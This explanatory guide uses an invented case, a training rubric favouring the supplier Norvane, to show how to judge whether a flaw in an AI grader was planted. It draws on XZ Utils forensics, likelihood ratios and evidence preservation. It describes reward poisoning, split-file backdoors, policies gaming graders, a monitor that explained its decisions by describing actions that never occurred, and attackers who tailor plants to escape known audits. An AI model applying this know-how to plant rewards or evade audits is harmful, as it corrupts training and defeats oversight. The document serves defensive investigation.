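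If several vendors' rows show the flaw, the lab should ask each vendor which model drafted the rubric, which contractors worked on it, and where the catalogs came from. It should also compare the wording of the criteria, because two that share an odd phrase or a mistake probably have a common source. The lab can then replace the suspected source, such as the catalog, and run the grid again. If Norvane's advantage disappears from all three rows, the flaw came from that source, and the lab can investigate whoever supplied it instead of the vendors.

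### Parts that are harmless alone

The row pattern in the actual Norvane grid doesn't show whether the rubric or the tasks are at fault. The obvious next step is to replace the rubric and the tasks one at a time with the second vendor's, while keeping the training judge.

| | Original rubric | Second vendor's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Second vendor's tasks | 0.2 | 0.1 |

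Norvane's advantage appears only when the delivery-terms criterion is used with the original catalog. A reviewer who tried the original rubric on other tasks would therefore find almost no advantage and conclude that the rubric was not at fault, while another who tried the original tasks with a different rubric would conclude the same about the tasks.

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested how well defenses handle this kind of combination in deployed models. They altered the code that prepares prompts and formats output, along with a settings file that the code reads. The output changed only when the two altered files matched. They left the model itself unchanged, and the output changes were harmless, such as an added banner. Inspectors could easily detect the condition when it was all in one file, but checking either file alone could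 miss it when it was split between them.

In the five main models, the changed output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases. It still appeared in 68% to 82% after the researchers scanned one of the files, filtered suspicious content or verified only the other parts of the software. These declines are a little hard to interpret, because verifying only the other parts left both altered files unchecked. This check had no obvious way to stop the change, yet the rate fell by 12 to 23 points. The researchers attribute such variation to how different tasks display and process the output. Their more useful result is that verifying the whole bundle, including both files, blocks any unauthorized change to either, which follows from the design.

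These were files used after training, and nobody has shown the same success rates for graders. The lab can still take the same precaution by having one person review the rubric, prompt template, scoring code and task files together. Splitting them between specialists would be efficient, but the specialists would probably miss the Norvane combination.

### Questions for the edit history

To learn why the criterion is there, the lab should find out who wrote it, when, what reason they gave, who approved it, and what else changed in the same edit. It should then check whether that reason is true.

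In the invented case, a contractor added the delivery-terms criterion in the third week of the project, with the note "buyers want firm dates." The same edit deleted two of the sample answers that the vendor used to check its rubric. Both recommended a rival and had scored well until then.

The contractor may have had an ordinary reason for deleting the two answers, though the deletion looks bad. If neither answer gave exact delivery terms, both would have failed the new criterion, and people often delete checks that no longer fit. The lab can test this explanation by looking at the other sample answers. If the contractor removed every answer that lacked exact terms, the edit was probably routine maintenance. If it kept Norvane answers with the same omission, routine maintenance doesn't explain the deletion.

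The lab should check the note in the same way. A buyer's request for firm dates, sent before the edit, would support it. Failing to find such a request is only weak evidence against the contractor, because people often write vague notes. A request that someone invented afterward would be much more serious.

Concealment is stronger evidence of intent than the flaw itself, and the lab should give more weight to anything hidden before the first complaint. People who make an honest mistake have no reason to hide it before they know about it, but once a customer complains, an embarrassed contractor may well delete messages about an innocent error.

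### How investigators read the XZ Utils records

The XZ Utils case shows what convincing evidence of intent looks like. The backdoor let an attacker run commands on a server through OpenSSH, a program for remote logins. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were using too much processing power. According to *Beneath the Mask* (2025), he too first presumed that the loss of performance was accidental. In his tests, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the altered library and 0.3 without it.

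In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) explained why the backdoor he had found seemed deliberate. Someone had hidden the code in files that were supposedly for testing, but no test used them. The code ran only under certain conditions, and Freund thought one of these was likely meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. The developer whose account was used had been making changes over several weeks and had discussed "fixes" for the resulting errors on mailing lists. Freund concluded that this developer was either directly involved or the victim of a severe break-in, and that the messages made a break-in less likely.

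The false explanations were especially revealing. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how Jia Tan published a supposed fix for some error reports on March 8, 2024, as a misdirection. The real fix came the next day, when he replaced the test files that contained the backdoor. He wrote that the original files had come from random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce, which would have sounded reasonable to anyone who didn't check what the files did.

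Part of the backdoor was also missing from the project's public edit history, because Jia Tan had added it only to the packages he released. The Norvane lab should therefore compare three versions of the rubric: the one in the vendor's history, the one the vendor delivered, and the one the training run loaded. If the criterion appears only in the loaded version, the vendor may not have been involved.

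*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) examined 1,020 edits and 307 mailing-list messages. Jia Tan had been active in the project for about two and a half years, and the malicious changes all came in 2024. His years of good work didn't show that he was honest, and a contractor's many unobjectionable rubrics would likewise be weak evidence of innocence.

### A change that is still in dispute

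The same records didn't make every contributor's intent clear. In June 2023, a contributor called Hans Jansen submitted two patches that let XZ Utils choose the fastest version of a function at startup. The backdoor later depended on this feature. The *Timeline* notes that the change could have been an innocent improvement on its own. But Jansen returned in March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt the backdoored version, and he has no other presence on the internet.

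Przymus and Durieux, who don't name the contributor, Jansen, write that it remains unclear whether the patches were genuine improvements or part of the attack. The stated reason for the patches was a small gain in speed, so checking that reason against the change doesn't help much. Most of the suspicion comes from what Jansen did nine months later.

*On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) identifies an even older edit, from November 2021, as the first suspicious one from Jia Tan's account. The paper says the edit's relevance to the backdoor is uncertain, even though investigators knew by then that the account's owner had planted it.

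The Norvane lab may end up in the same position. If the delivery-terms criterion works as described in its note and buyers do want firm dates, the lab can't tell from the edit alone why the contractor wrote it. It would have to look at the contractor's other conduct, such as whether they suggested Norvane's catalog as a source or objected when someone proposed adding delivery terms for the rivals.

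### How edit records can mislead

The name on an edit may belong to someone who did nothing wrong. On February 28, 2024, a change to XZ Utils introduced a typo that disabled a security feature. The *Timeline* attributes the change to Jia Tan, but the records list Lasse Collin, the project's longtime maintainer, as the committer (the person who added it to the project). Collin may have missed the typo, or someone may have forged his name. The *Timeline* describes the first explanation as more likely. A later review by Tukaani, the project behind XZ Utils, found no signs of forged committer names, but the edits lacked the digital signatures that would have ruled out forgery.

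An investigator who relied on that name would have accused a victim of the attack. A rubric editor can also unknowingly make a change that someone else planted, for instance when the examples they work from contain false corrections.

The times and places in edit records can also mislead. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, suspected that unusual time zones on some of Jia Tan's edits came from trips to an intelligence agency. Hess (2024) replied in the same discussion that many of those edits listed Collin as the committer and looked like patches Collin had processed. Two days later, Colomar reported a mistake in his analysis. Some of the recent time zones seemed to come from Jia Tan reworking Collin's edits, which can happen in ordinary software development.

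Someone could also have stolen the contractor's account. If the contractor denies making the edit, the lab should ask for login records and check whether the edit came from the usual device at a usual time. A digital signature helps, but it identifies a key, not the person using it. Tukaani's *xz backdoor* uses signatures to tell the two maintainers' releases apart and states that Jia Tan created and signed both backdoored versions.

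Many vendors will have much poorer records than an open-source project. Several contractors may share one login, or a manager may paste the final rubric into a spreadsheet that keeps no history. The lab should therefore expect a careless vendor to have missing records, whether or not the vendor is honest. A missing history is more suspicious if the vendor has a full one for every other criterion in the batch.

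### What to preserve before fixing the grader

The lab should copy the evidence before it corrects the rubric, questions the vendor or closes anyone's account, because acting first could cut off its own access to the evidence. After Freund's announcement, for example, GitHub disabled the XZ Utils repository, which broke the links in his message, and Patrakov (2024) had to reply with new links to a surviving copy. GitHub also suspended both maintainers' accounts, including Collin's, which it restored on April 2.

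It should keep:

1. The rubric, prompt template, scoring code and task files, both as the vendor delivered them and as the training run used them.
2. The exact judge version and its settings, including the temperature.
3. The full text of the training answers, with a separate score from each part of the grader.
4. Model checkpoints from before, during and after the rise in Norvane recommendations.
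5. The complete edit history, including deleted drafts, sample answers, review comments and approvals.
6. The material the rubric writer worked from, such as catalogs and lists of supposed judge errors.
7. Login and access records for everyone who could change the grader, at the lab as well as the vendor.
8. The contract, the original specification and any messages about the criterion.

Someone who didn't help create the grader should make the copies, record a digital fingerprint of each file, and store them where nobody under investigation can change them. The vendor's own records are harder to secure, because asking for them may warn the person who planted the reward. Requesting the full history of the whole batch as part of a routine quality review would reveal less than asking about one sentence.

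If the judge is a hosted model, the lab can't copy it. In the essay-grading audit from *LLM Judges as Raters*, upgrading to a newer model in the same family moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. The lab should therefore finish the substitution tests, the trigger tests and the grid while the original version is still available, and save every score.

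## Weighing the evidence and deciding what to do

The Norvane lab now has several findings that could point to a plant. The judge favors one supplier, mainly when the buyer is a public body, and the vendor's tasks mention that supplier far more often than its rivals. None of these findings settles the question alone. To combine them, the lab can use a standard formula:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each finding

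The prior odds are the odds that someone planted the behavior, rather than it arising by accident, before the lab considers the findings. The posterior odds are the same odds after the lab considers them. Odds of 1 to 3 mean a 25% chance that the behavior was planted. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a finding is if someone planted the behavior than if it arose by accident.

### How forensic scientists use the ratio

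In court, a forensic scientist supplies only the likelihood ratio. The Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for England and Wales, *Forensic science activities* (2026), explains why this ratio can't show which account is true. Even if a finding is much more probable under one account than another, which account is more likely also depends on all the other evidence.

*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), written for the Royal Statistical Society, gives an extreme example from investigations of nurses and doctors suspected of killing patients. Investigators often don't know whether anyone committed a crime. A cluster of deaths might be a million times more probable if a nurse is a murderer than if the deaths occurred by chance, but so few nurses are murderers that coincidence could still be the better explanation.

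The ratio also compares only two explanations, and both could be false, as ENFSI (2015) notes in its *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science*. The Norvane lab should therefore count every innocent explanation as an accident, including a rubric writer's open preference for Norvane. Otherwise it can't convert the odds into a probability of a plant. It would probably also overstate the ratio, because a criterion that favors Norvane is less surprising from someone who spent ten years buying from the company.

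ENFSI, a network of European forensic institutes, recommends estimating the probabilities before seeing any results. The Norvane lab already has its results, so it should ask a colleague who hasn't seen them to make the estimates. That colleague should also estimate how much the opposite result would have changed the odds. Suppose 40% of plants and 10% of accidents depend on a trigger. Finding a trigger would then multiply the odds of a plant by 4. Finding none would multiply them by 0.67 (60% ÷ 90%), and the lab would have to count that result too.

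### The Norvane calculation

The numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 200, meaning one plant for every 200 judges that policies exploited by accident. A reward that favors a particular target has a likelihood ratio of 5, dependence on a trigger 4, and supporting prompts 10.

| Assumptions | Odds of a plant | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prior of 1 to 200, all three ratios multiplied | 200 to 200 | 50% |
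| Target and trigger counted together as 6 | 60 to 200 | 23% |
| Target and trigger as 6, no supporting prompts | 6 to 200 | 3% |
| Target and trigger as 6, supporting prompts, prior of 1 to 20 | 60 to 20 | 75% |

The probability drops from 50% to 23% because the target and the trigger overlap as evidence. The ratio of 4 compares all plants with all accidents, but once the lab knows that the reward favors one supplier, it should compare only plants and accidents that favor one supplier. Such accidents often work through a detail, such as delivery terms, that matters in some orders more than others. If a third of them depend on a trigger, compared with 40% of the plants, the trigger multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The target and trigger together then multiply the odds by 5 × 1.2 = 6, instead of 20.

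The Forensic Science Regulator warns that treating related observations as independent risks "double-counting" them. When many findings overlap, *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* recommends a Bayesian network, a diagram of how facts influence one another, with probabilities attached. In a diagram of the Norvane case, the supplier catalog would have arrows to both the tasks and the rubric, because it could have shaped both.

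Carelessly multiplying p-values helped to convict an innocent person, the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk. At her trial, a criminologist put the probability of so many deaths occurring on her shifts by chance at 1 in 342 million. He had multiplied three p-values, one for each hospital where she had worked. A product of p-values tends to shrink with every hospital added, even if nothing unusual happened at any of them. For example, three values of 0.5 multiply to 0.125. Green and colleagues, who also criticize the data and the statistical model, say the true probability may have been as high as 1 in 25. A court acquitted de Berk in 2010.

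Without the supporting prompts, the probability of a plant in the Norvane case falls from 23% to 3%, so the lab should check that evidence first. If the task writer and the rubric writer both worked from Norvane's catalog for convenience, the ratio for the supporting prompts might be 2 instead of 10, which would make the odds 12 to 200, or about 6%. Finding out who chose the catalog could easily be more useful than another week of scoring experiments.

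With prior odds of 1 to 20 instead of 1 to 200, the same findings give a 75% probability of a plant instead of 23%. A confirmed break-in at the vendor, or an earlier plant by the same contractor, might justify the higher prior. But if the lab chose 1 to 20 because rewards for a named company are more suspicious than rewards for long answers, it would have to leave out the target finding's ratio of 5 to avoid counting that finding twice.

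Investigators should therefore be careful about giving a manager a single number. Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, note that few texts explain how a recipient should use a likelihood ratio. It would be more helpful to show the manager what a combined ratio of 60 means under several priors. The probability of a plant is about 3% with prior odds of 1 to 2,000, 23% with 1 to 200 and 75% with 1 to 20. If people at the lab can't agree on a prior within that range, they don't yet know whether a plant is likely.

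### False leads from a wide search

The prior of 1 to 200 applies to a lab that began with one exploited judge. A lab that searches all its graders for anything suspicious should use a much lower prior for each feature it examines.

Suppose 1% of harmless reward features look targeted. An audit of 1,000 features would produce about ten false leads. If one feature in 10,000 is a plant, those 1,000 features would include 0.1 plants on average. Even if every plant looked targeted, the odds that a particular lead was a plant would be about 1 to 100.

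Green and colleagues illustrate the problem with 1,000 events that fall on random days of a year. The chance that a particular day has eight or more events is below 1%, but the chance that at least one day does is above 93%. If someone noticed such a day and then calculated how unlikely it was, the low probability would be very weak evidence that the events weren't random.

The lab should record how many features it screened and retest every lead on new answers. Retesting will rule out most leads that were due to chance, but not accidental flaws that really do favor one company, so the lab still has to find out how those flaws arose.

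### What each finding is worth

No study has measured these likelihood ratios for judges. The values below are invented and only show roughly how a lab might rank its findings.

| Finding | Illustrative ratio | Commonest innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward favors one target | 5 | A sensible criterion that only the target happens to meet | Exchange names throughout the task, then look for ties between the vendor and every supplier |
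| The reward depends on a trigger | 4 alone, 1.2 after counting the target | The condition matters to real buyers | Give other buyers the same requirements and see whether the extra reward follows |
| The tasks contain supporting prompts | 10 | The tasks and the rubric share a source, or the buyer asked for that topic | Compare the tasks with the order and find out who chose the source |
| The flaw follows one vendor's material | 1 to 2 | An ordinary mistake in that vendor's rubric | Replace the rubric and tasks separately, then look for shared tools and contractors |
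| Someone hid the change before anyone complained | 20 | Poor record-keeping or routine cleanup | Compare how the same person handled other criteria |

The vendor pattern has a low ratio because it mostly shows where the flaw is.

Concealment has the highest ratio. Suppose the lab would find it in 50% of plants and 2.5% of accidents. Adding it to the other Norvane findings would raise the odds of a plant from 60:200 to 1,200:200, or about 86%. If the lab had complete records and found no concealment, the odds would fall to about 31:200, or 13%. If the records were missing, the lab couldn't lower the odds this way.

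The murders by the English doctor Harold Shipman show how much this kind of evidence can add. Other doctors had noticed an unusually high death rate among his patients, but a police investigation in 1998 found too little evidence to charge him. Police later learned of altered wills that left patients' assets to Shipman, and then found that he had falsified medical records to make healthy patients look ill. Green and colleagues add that a careful, open-minded search that finds no such evidence can strongly suggest an innocent explanation.

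Likelihood ratios varied widely in related filtering tests by Draganov and colleagues. A flag from the semantic filter had a ratio of 68 for the turkey prompts. For the written UK prompts, the language-model filter flagged 7% of the supporting prompts and 3% of the clean ones, a ratio of about 2.3. For UK prompts picked from an existing dataset, the same filter flagged 23% and 16%, a ratio of about 1.4. These ratios apply to individual prompts in known attacks, so a lab investigating a whole batch couldn't safely use any of them.

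*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) also tested whether language models can distinguish reward hacking from honest behavior. The better monitor wrongly flagged 1 of 35 honest failures, but with so few cases, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from less than 0.1% to about 15%. In one test, a smaller monitor flagged all 25 exploit episodes and none of 25 honest look-alikes, but it explained its decisions by describing actions that hadn't occurred. When given additional structured evidence, it flagged 15 of the 25 look-alikes, so a flag could have been at most 1.7 times as likely for an exploit as for a look-alike.

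*BenchShield* (2026) reported an even less useful result for a model that saw only the task, the agent's actions and the outcome. The model flagged 35% of reward hacks and 62.5% of clean runs. The test had only 40 runs, too few to conclude that a flag is evidence against hacking, but the results give no reason to treat one as evidence of hacking. Even a perfect monitor of this kind would show only that the policy had exploited its grader, not why the grader rewarded the behavior.

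If the Norvane lab estimates its ratios from experience, it should say so, as the Forensic Science Regulator requires of expert witnesses. It should also report them only roughly, because a figure such as "a combined ratio of 58.7" would suggest more precision than anyone has. On the regulator's scale, a finding with a ratio between 3 and 10 is "slightly more probable" under one account, and most of the Norvane findings are in that range.

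### Verdicts and actions

The lab should save the evidence, remove the reward and retrain the model whether the reward was planted or accidental, because customers get the same bad advice either way. It must also keep the affected answers out of later training data, or the next model may learn the preference from them.

The verdict affects what the lab does about the vendor and about other people who might have the same problem.

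| Verdict | Vendor's other deliveries | Notification | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident likely (below 5%) | Search for the same mistake and check a sample | Report the flaw to the vendor | Ask for a correction |
| Undetermined (5% to 80%) | Re-examine everything from the same people and sources | Ask for records and tell other known buyers about the flaw, without alleging a motive | Hold new deliveries until the review ends |
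| Plant likely (above 80%, with support from records or witnesses) | Re-examine every delivery, including those that passed earlier checks | Tell security staff, lawyers, the vendor's management, other known buyers and affected customers | Suspend the work and use any audit rights |

The boundaries depend on how harmful each kind of mistake would be, so a lab facing different harms should move them. Suppose a full re-examination costs $100,000 and would prevent $2 million in losses if there was a plant. It would be worthwhile if the probability of a plant was above 5%, because 5% of $2 million is $100,000. If wrongly accusing someone is four times as bad as failing to accuse a guilty person, an accusation would be justified only if the probability of guilt was above 80%.

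A high probability based only on scores isn't enough for "plant likely." The target, the trigger and the supporting prompts could all have the same innocent explanation, and nobody has measured their ratios. The 75% in the Norvane calculation would therefore still be undetermined, as would the original 23%, which is high enough to justify a full re-examination but far too low for an accusation.

A verdict of "plant likely" doesn't identify the culprit either. The Forensic Science Regulator separates questions about where something came from, what somebody did, and whether it was an offense. In the Norvane case, the lab can trace the uplift to a criterion and investigate why the contractor wrote it, but a court would have to decide whether writing it was fraud.

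Notices to the vendor and other labs should describe what the lab measured. For example, the lab could write that recommendations naming Norvane scored 1.1 points higher than those naming a typical rival, and attach the criterion. It shouldn't write that the results are "consistent with" tampering, because they are also consistent with an honest mistake. For much the same reason, the regulator advises experts against using that phrase when they have only one side's account.

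### Accusing an honest vendor

If a lab accused the vendor whenever the probability of a plant was 23%, it would be wrong about three times in four. The accusation could be false even if someone did plant the reward, because an intruder may have altered what the vendor delivered.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) describes an example from October 2026. Developers use LiteLLM to connect software to AI models. Its makers had accidentally published a key in May and failed to revoke it. An attacker used the key to take control of the project's code and distribute a version that stole login credentials. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Users received the harmful code through LiteLLM's normal channel, although LiteLLM was also a victim.

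An earlier attack through LiteLLM led to the Mercor breach. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*, citing WIRED, reports that Meta's pause was indefinite and that other major labs were reconsidering their work with the firm. An honest vendor loses business during a pause even if no one accuses it of wrongdoing, so the lab should say what evidence would end the pause.

Re-examining a vendor's work can also produce false evidence against the vendor. Gossip had cast suspicion on De Berk for months when a child in her care died suddenly. Hospital officials then identified eight more deaths or resuscitations during her shifts as suspicious. Reviewers who know that a vendor is under suspicion may likewise find something odd in each of its rubrics. The Norvane lab should mix this vendor's deliveries with those of other vendors and remove the names before anyone reviews them.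 If reviewers flag 6% of this vendor's criteria and 5% of the others', they have found little reason for suspicion.

### Fixing one flaw and leaving the others

Suppose the contractor who wrote the delivery-terms criterion also wrote 60 other rubrics and, if dishonest, planted a reward in one out of 20. Fixing only that criterion would then leave three planted rewards if the contractor was dishonest. At a 23% probability that the criterion was planted, the expected number left is about 0.7, which is enough to justify reading the 60 rubrics.

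These rewards could favor other companies or depend on other conditions, so searching only for Norvane's name would miss them. If the cause was a convenient catalog, the lab should instead look for other tasks and criteria that draw on that catalog. A lab that doesn't know which explanation is right should run both searches.

### Whether intent matters

If the lab found and fixed every flaw, intent would matter mainly for deciding whom to trust and whom to warn. The lab has to fix every flaw whether or not someone planted it, and customers don't care why a model gave them bad advice. The lab can also drop a vendor for poor quality without proving dishonesty.

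But a lab can fix only the flaws it finds, and it is likely to miss more planted flaws than honest mistakes, because someone who plants rewards can learn what the audit checks and put the next one elsewhere. Forethought suggests that attackers might have a very strong advantage if they can repeatedly test their methods against a defender's audits, and that AI companies may then need to restrict access to details of those audits.

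Suppose an audit catches 80% of accidental flaws but only 20% of planted ones, because whoever planted them knows how the audit works. Out of ten flaws, the audit would miss two if they were accidental and eight if they were planted. A lab that ignored intent would see a clean report in both cases. A lab that suspected a plant would have reason to use new tests, keep them secret from anyone who could have altered the grader, and examine deliveries that had already passed.

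Fixing flaws also doesn't take away a dishonest person's access, but the lab can limit that access without first proving intent. At 23%, it could reasonably withhold the audit tests from the contractor and have a second person review the contractor's work while the investigation continues.
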